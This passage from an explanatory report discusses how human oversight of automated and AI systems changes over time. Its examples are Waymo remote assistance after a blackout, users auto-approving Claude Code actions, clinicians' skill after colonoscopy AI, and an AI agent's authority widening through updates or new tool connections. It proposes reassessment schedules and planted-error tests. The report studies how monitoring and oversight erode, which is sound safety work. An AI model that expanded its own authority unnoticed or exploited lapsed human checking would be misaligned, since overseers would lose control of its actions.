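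Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they request confirmation less often. These changes should prevent a similar queue, but they also let the software make some decisions that a person used to confirm, although the cars, the streets and the official level of automation have not changed.

The DMV's new reports would miss most of what happened that evening because they cover only immobilised vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, which excludes the 96%. The Public Utilities Commission's definition is closer to what other road users experienced, because it covers stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Neither definition measures how long cars wait for an answer. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds,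 which directly addresses the dispatchers' problem.

### How reliance grows with experience

Operators can also give a machine more authority without changing the software. The clearest logs of this come from programming, where most mistakes endanger nobody. Anthropic studied Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users have to approve each action by default, but they can choose to approve everything automatically.

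The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reports a share above 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

These users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which is the change Bainbridge worried about in process plants. The extra interruptions are mildly reassuring, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent makes mistakes more often. A log of interruptions cannot show how many errors the user missed.

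Growing trust is only one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic notes, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. The product also improved during the period. And people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times, so the experienced group may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so it is better suited to describing how people use the tool than to tracking how individuals change.

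In the logs, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. An assessor in a control room who tracked only the typical interaction could similarly miss the few occasions when nobody had checked the system for an hour.

### Whether unaided skill fades

The most direct evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study of how clinicians perform without AI after they have been using it. In that study, as the review describes it, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at procedures done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

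The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The result is worrying, but the study did not assign procedures at random, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed. For instance, if doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them.

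A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
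|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds was a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The studies also counted different things. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

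Together, the two studies make a loss of skill over months plausible but far from certain. Neither covers the years that a pilot or controller might spend working with an assistant. Bainbridge's argument also concerned a harder skill, taking over a process that has already gone wrong, whereas these doctors were doing a routine task without help.

Aviation could borrow the Norwegian design. An airline could have the same pilots fly a difficult approach by hand in a simulator before it introduces a new assistant and every year afterwards. The tower controllers who planned to use their assistant only in heavy traffic, partly to protect their skills, would need a similar test, because practising unaided in lighter traffic may not prepare them to lose the assistant when the airport is busy.

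Air traffic services can still collect such a baseline for the tower assistant and NATS's AI agents, because both were at the simulation stage in mid-2026.

### Authority that expands unnoticed

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that the same AI agent may behave differently from one session to the next. An update can change what the agent does well and how it fails. Its developer may revise its instructions or safety rules, or connect it to more tools. Its memory of earlier sessions can also change which information it uses. Users do not control all of these changes and may not know about them.

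Teammates usually understand each other better as they work together, because each corrects their expectations of the others. Lou and colleagues argue that this may fail if the agent keeps changing. An operator could have an accurate understanding of last month's system and grow more confident in that outdated understanding with each uneventful shift.

The paper is a theoretical commentary, so it does not show how often this happens. Waymo's response to the blackout fits part of the argument, since an update moved some decisions from people to software. But Waymo described the change to a regulator, so it was not silent. EASA's proposed rules against systems learning while in service would also give aviation some protection.

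A system's authority can change without a new model. Suppose an airport connected the tower assistant to a data link so that it could send clearances directly to aircraft. A test of the model would find no difference, because its sequences would be as good as before, but sequences that used to be advice would now be sent to aircraft as instructions. At each assessment, the assessor should list everything the system can act on and compare that list with the previous one.

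### When to assess again

Updates and new conditions occur on known dates, so they can trigger a new assessment. Reliance and skill change gradually, so they need to be assessed on a fixed schedule. The table lists suggested records and compares them with California's rules for driverless cars.

| Change | What to record | When to reassess | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or tools | Decisions the machine now makes alone; everything it can act on; results on a fixed set of scenarios | Before any update that changes who decides or acts, or how the machine ranks hazards | An update alone needs no fresh approval |
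| Permitted conditions | Failures and requests for help, per mile or per flight, in the new conditions only | Before the change, and again after a few weeks of service | Fresh approval, an updated safety case and test miles |
| Remote support | Longest waits as well as averages; vehicles per assistant | When the fleet outgrows the staff, or after a surge | Emergency calls answered within 30 seconds; no limit on how long a car may wait |
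| Reliance | Time spent checking proposals; share of planted errors caught | Every six months, or sooner if checking times fall | Not among the changes that need approval |
| Unaided skill | Performance without the machine, compared with a baseline from before its introduction | Every year | Not among the changes that need approval |

The six-month and one-year intervals are guesses, because no study has followed operators long enough to show how quickly either change happens. Full assessments after every minor update would be impractical, but a developer can run the fixed scenarios automatically each time. Waymo says it already checks in every release cycle whether its software rejects unsafe suggestions from remote staff. After the school bus incident, those checks should include a remote assistant who wrongly reports that the way is clear.

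Planting errors takes more effort. An assessor needs about 200 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. Twenty controllers could each face ten in a simulator, or somewhat more if some controllers are much better at catching errors than others. Ten errors are too few to judge any one controller, so the result would describe the tower as a whole.
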